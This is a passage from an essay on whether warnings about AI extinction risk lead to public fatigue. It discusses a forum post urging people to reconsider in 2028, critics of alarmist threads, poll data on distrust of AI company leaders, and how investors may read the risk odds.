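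Hoes and Gilardi's result also counts against complete numbness, because participants who had gone numb would not have reacted to one more headline. But the experiments measured the effect of reading headlines on a single occasion, and fatigue builds up over months. No published experiment appears to have tested repeated exposure to warnings of AI extinction. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by texting people warnings about AI, as Pillai and colleagues did with headlines about corporate misconduct, and varying how many each person received.

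### The case against scaring people

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on a forum where people have discussed AI risk for many years, compares a house on fire with a house sinking into quicksand over decades. Frightening the people in the burning house makes sense because they can run out, but people who stay frightened in the sinking house will end up exhausted and no safer. The post says the movement against AI risk has spent about two decades scaring people into action, and that this has led to burnout and a belief that the ends justify the means. It also describes warnings that always seem to be getting more urgent while the events they predict never arrive, and proposes that everyone reconsider if the world in 2028 feels much as it did when the post appeared.

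One respondent objects that most people with short timelines expect the critical period in the 2030s, so the absence of disaster by 2028 would tell them little. This is right about the probabilities, but it doesn't address exhaustion. A forecast can be very hard to live with for ten years, even if ten quiet years are consistent with it. However, the post is mainly about committed members of a small community who think about doom far more than the average voter does, so its argument probably applies better to researchers at a lab than to the public.

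Forlini complains that warnings like Coxon's leave people anxious and unsure what to do. She faults him for naming no project to shut down, no law to pass and no specific incident of negligence, and thinks he is "more likely to create anxiety than change". Other people's reactions partly support her. One reader of Newport's blog wrote of being appalled but powerless, and another could see no way out. Warnings should say what the listener can do, and Coxon's thread would have been better if it had. But the thread did lead to more than anxiety, since politicians were proposing treaties and bans within two days and critics were soon discussing the temporary ban he had suggested.

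Newport says that arguing against AI hype had exhausted him and that he had been trying to stop. Critics predict this kind of fatigue, but the posts from Anthropic's staff made him angry enough to write again. He doesn't believe today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent, and he thinks the labs should stop building the most dangerous ones, which run for days without supervision. The reaction on his blog was more distrust than boredom, and some readers suspected that the companies were stirring up fear to win rules that would shut out smaller rivals.

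Many Americans seem to fear AI even though they distrust the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in those leaders, and 73% are concerned about human survival. Since the two figures add up to 147%, at least 47% must hold both views. Unlike the farmers who ignored the boy who cried wolf, these people may be afraid because they don't trust the people in charge of AI.

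### What investors may hear

Investors may take the same odds as a sign of power. Axios notes that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The odds give an investor who cares only about money little reason to stay away. A 10% chance that everyone dies lowers his expected return by about a tenth, but believing the technology is that powerful might lead him to double his estimate of what the company will earn if people survive. This doesn't show that the warnings raised Anthropic's price. But if investors stay calm about the odds, the reason may be that the odds never alarmed them, rather than habituation.
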